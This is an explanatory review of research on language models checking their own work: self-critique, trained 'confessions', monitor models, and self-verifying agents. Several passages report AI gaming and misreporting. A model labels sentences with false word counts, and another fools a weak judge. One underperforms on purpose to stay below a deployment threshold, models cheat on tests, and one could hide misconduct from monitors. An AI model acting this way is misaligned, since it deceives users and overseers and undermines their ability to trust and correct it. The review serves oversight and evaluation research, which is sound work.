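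The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, even though the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The model could therefore fix a response without accurately describing what was wrong with it.

This success probably depended on the task. The experimenters chose requests that would usually produce harmful responses, so revision had few good responses to make worse. In the accuracy formula for self-review, the possible gain is also largest when most first answers are bad. The model could also easily produce a better response, because it only had to decline and explain why. A model that has written a wrong proof may have no similarly easy way to produce a better one.

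In the second stage, a model read pairs of responses and chose the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues used these choices to train another model, whose scores became the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones, and it rarely gave evasive answers. With too much training, however, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful requests. Such phrases may have earned high scores without improving the responses.

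Developers can also train a model to check its own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much more accurate at this after training. They also became better at checking other models' solutions and at correcting errors while they reasoned.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failures. After answering a request, the model receives a separate instruction to write a "confession" that lists the explicit and implied instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further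 reward for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts would be hard to guarantee, then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it correctly reported that it had not met the requirement, but the user still had a letter with the wrong sentence lengths.

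OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and similar behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

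Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. A reward for honesty cannot make a model report a mistake it has not detected. Confessions should therefore work best for violations the model has detected, and worst for the undetected mistakes that much of the research on reasoning is about.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns a higher reward on average. When asked to confess, the model could deny cheating and fool the judge half the time, or it could show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts the honest account more than half the time, honesty earns a higher reward on average than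 denial.

An experiment with the word-count task supports this argument. OpenAI scored both the answers and the confessions with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

A wrong word count is one of the easiest faults to admit and confirm, so it may be harder to get a model to admit other violations. A judge can check an admission by looking at the fault it describes, but checking a denial may require searching the whole answer for faults, which can be as hard as evaluating the answer in the first place.

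Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had broken a particular requirement and less likely to write that it was unsure what had happened. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to fail deliberately because developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, which were borderline cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

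Confessions also have a fixed format, so they may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought can sometimes reveal. In a preliminary comparison, another model tried to detect certain influences on an answer, such as a hint or a bias. It often did worse when given the confession than when given the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases.

### A second model as the detector

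A model that gets an answer wrong because it misunderstands something may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this in six models with questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. This held after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of this range and about 90% at the high end.

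Whether a model changes a wrong answer depends on how plausible the answer seems, as well as on who wrote it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that when a model checked wrong answers it had not written, it changed 99% of those unrelated to the question but only 75% of the most plausible ones. A model's own mistakes are likely to seem plausible to it, as are those of a similar model. A second model should therefore help most when it tends to make different mistakes from the first.

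Some faults are hard for any reader to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used 400 scenarios in *Critical or Compliant?*, each combining an image with a short text. For each scenario, a model explained step by step why something was or was not morally acceptable. The experimenters then left out an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They showed one explanation to each of 800 people and also tested six models.

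| Share of explanations in which the reader reported an error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Step left out | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the unaltered explanations. Omissions were the hardest faults for both people and models to catch, probably because a missing step, unlike a contradiction, leaves nothing in the text to point to. However, some people may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to mention.

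The models' results depended heavily on the prompt, so a detection rate describes a model and its prompt together. The models caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the possible types of error. They wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations with either prompt. When asked specifically about omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of the sound explanations.

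A list of possible faults also helped in a monitor for mathematical and other reasoning. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model monitor another's chain of thought. After each new step, the monitor used the problem and all the reasoning so far to decide whether that step had any of nine faults, such as a miscalculation or an endless loop. If it found one, it stopped the other model.

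The best version, which used Gemini 3 Flash, located the first faulty step in 87.1% of 450 faulty chains, compared with 63.1% without the list of faults. It wrongly flagged two of 193 sound chains (1.04%). But it located only 42% of the faults in which the reasoning ignored a condition stated in the problem, another case where the reader has to notice something missing. Many of the faulty chains came from models under deliberate attack, so the overall score may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

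Stopping a model does not repair its work, so a system that uses such a monitor also needs a way to continue. The monitor can also act too late, because it treats a blank line as the end of a step. In one case, a model got stuck in a loop without writing any blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step, and checking it only added to the delay.

False alarms can be far more common in other settings. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors of simulated household tasks. In one task, someone making instant coffee uses a fork instead of a spoon and forgets to stir. The models read the actions one at a time and estimated the chance that an error had just occurred. They monitored 60 tasks, half of which contained errors.

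With reasoning turned on, the larger models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised their first alarm at the right moment in 42% to 50% of the tasks with errors, and raised a false alarm in 30% to 77% of the correct tasks. The human reference raised its first alarm at the right moment in 73% of the tasks with errors, and raised a false alarm in 17% of the correct ones. The 17% is uncertain because it represents five false alarms in only 30 correct tasks.

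These monitors tracked actions instead of reasoning, so the rates cannot be applied directly to a chain of thought. But any real-time monitor has a similar problem with omissions. Someone who has not stirred the coffee may still be about to do it. Until the task is over, the monitor cannot reliably distinguish a missed step from a late one, so it has to wait or risk a false alarm.

### When the repair is missing from the text

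A monitor that reads a chain of thought can also be misled when the model repairs a mistake without writing the repair down, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the egg problem. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the model had got the problem wrong. A monitor that stopped the model at 3 + 4 = 6 would have detected a real mistake but interrupted a response that was about to end correctly.

Such cases also make the text less trustworthy as a record of how the model reached its answer. If a model can depart from faulty reasoning without the text showing it, it might also depart from sound reasoning. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the answer the reasoning supports with the one the model gave. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a business plan, where the same reasoning could support several conclusions.

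A confession might reveal some of what the chain of thought leaves out. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can access its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including anything it did not put into words. They have not yet tested how much this helps. One test would compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers.

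Human readers do not reliably catch errors in a misleading explanation. In the tests by Park and colleagues, people reported errors in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording but only 40.5% of those with confident wording. People who missed an error in a flawed explanation trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound one (3.12 versus 3.23 on a seven-point scale).

### Mistakes and misconduct

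Most experiments on reasoning errors study honest mistakes, where the model is trying to get the right answer and fixing an error it notices serves that aim. In misconduct, the model may know that it has broken an instruction and have no intention of correcting this. The model that wrote false word counts had already noted that the counts might not be exact, so it did not need help finding the problem. It did not fix the problem, and it made the letter look as if it met the requirement.

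Models may detect their own misconduct more often than their own arithmetic mistakes, because a model that deliberately took a shortcut has information about what it did, which a model that miscalculated may lack. OpenAI's model was more likely to confess to deliberate misbehaviour than to a failure caused by confusion, which supports this explanation.

Repair rates are even harder to carry over from mistakes to deliberate shortcuts. A model that fails to fix a wrong sum probably cannot find the error or work out the right result, but a model that leaves a deliberate shortcut in place may be able to fix it. Training the model to repair its mistakes would not solve that problem, and asking it to revise its answer could lead it to hide the shortcut better. A report to someone else is more useful, because that person can decide what to do.

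A model that wanted to hide its misconduct would be most likely to leave out whatever it most wanted to hide, which could be the most serious violations, whereas a model checking its arithmetic is most likely to miss the mistakes that are hard for it to recognise. OpenAI found little sign of such hiding in its tests, where most misses came from confusion. But the tests covered particular kinds of misbehaviour that the company had set out to provoke, so they give limited evidence about a model trying to deceive whoever reads its confessions.

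It can be hard to tell a model's mistake from misconduct. A model may take a shortcut because it cannot do the task properly, and it may have only a vague indication that the shortcut is wrong. Evaluators need to know whether the result was wrong, what the model could have done, and what information it had.

### The case for self-checking

Self-checking is convenient because it needs no second model, and the model already has the whole task in its context. It can also be easy to train, because the judge that scores confessions does not need to know in advance whether the model broke an instruction. Developers can therefore train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on safety tests.

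Self-checking can also improve as models become more capable. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though the flaws in those answers were harder to find. However, the gap between how well models judged a summary and how well they explained its flaws stayed about the same.

The strongest case comes from agents that can test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each attempt, they identified the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh system and ran the official test. This showed whether the solution was right when the agent checked it, which a final score cannot show.

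The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, detected 61.4% of the wrong ones, and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. Their work after the first solution raised accuracy by 25.4 percentage points on average, far more than self-review usually adds in mathematics. Unlike in intrinsic self-correction, the agents had the advantage of being able to run their programs and see the results.

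The repair rate ranged from 23.7% to 75.7%, and agents that repaired more of the errors they detected almost always had higher final accuracy. This does not prove that repair matters more than detection, because a repaired solution counts towards final accuracy and a more capable agent is likely to be better at both repairing errors and solving tasks.

Luo and colleagues then trained three smaller agents to check and repair their own work. Each agent wrote a first solution, and a stronger model took over to check it and fix any errors. Training on these demonstrations raised the share of tasks that the agents completed by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. The share was also 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than after training on solutions written entirely by the stronger model. As in Kumar and colleagues' work, models benefited more from practice on their own mistakes than on another model's.

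*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) similarly argues for combining detection and recovery. It proposes training models to write intermediate claims that a checker can test with little compute, and to revise their reasoning when a claim fails.

### What to measure before relying on a self-check

An evaluator should start with how often the model is wrong in the work it will do, because this affects how far an alarm or a pass can be trusted. Luo and colleagues found that 92.7% of the agents' alarms were justified, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were right. These rates imply that about 31% of the first solutions were right. The table shows approximate results for easier tasks, where 90% of first solutions are right, assuming the checks keep the same detection and false alarm rates.

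| | 31% of first solutions right | 90% of first solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are justified | 93% | 41% |
| Passed solutions that are right | 51% | 95% |

On the hard tasks, an alarm is strong evidence of an error, but a pass is only weak evidence that there is none. On the easy tasks, a pass is fairly reliable, but most alarms are false. A developer who tested the agents only on hard tasks could badly misjudge how they would behave on easy ones.

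The evaluator should also measure:

- **Detection and false alarms.** These rates should come from mistakes that the model makes naturally, with the same prompt that the finished system will use. Omissions need a separate figure, because a good average can hide a failure to catch them.
- **The value of a second model.** Testing both models on the same wrong answers shows whether the second one catches mistakes that the first one misses.
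- **Repair and damage.** If the model will revise its work, the evaluator needs to know how many detected errors it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. The fair comparison is with new attempts that use the same amount of computation.
- **Unreported violations.** If the model will report its own failures, the evaluator should divide the number it does not report by the number of actual violations. Honest mistakes and deliberate shortcuts need separate rates.
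- **The response to reports.** Someone has to be able to act on a report in time, and too many false alarms may lead people to ignore the real ones.
- **Agreement with a better judge.** If the model's judgements will serve as a training signal, a stronger evaluator should check whether its outputs really improve as their scores rise.
- **Agreement between reasoning and answer.** If people will monitor the chain of thought, the evaluator should measure how often the model's answer differs from the one its reasoning supports.

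Misconduct needs separate tests in which the evaluator gives the model an opportunity and a reason to cheat, and has an independent way to find out whether it did. Without that independent check, the evaluator couldn't distinguish an honest report that nothing went wrong from a successful attempt to hide cheating.
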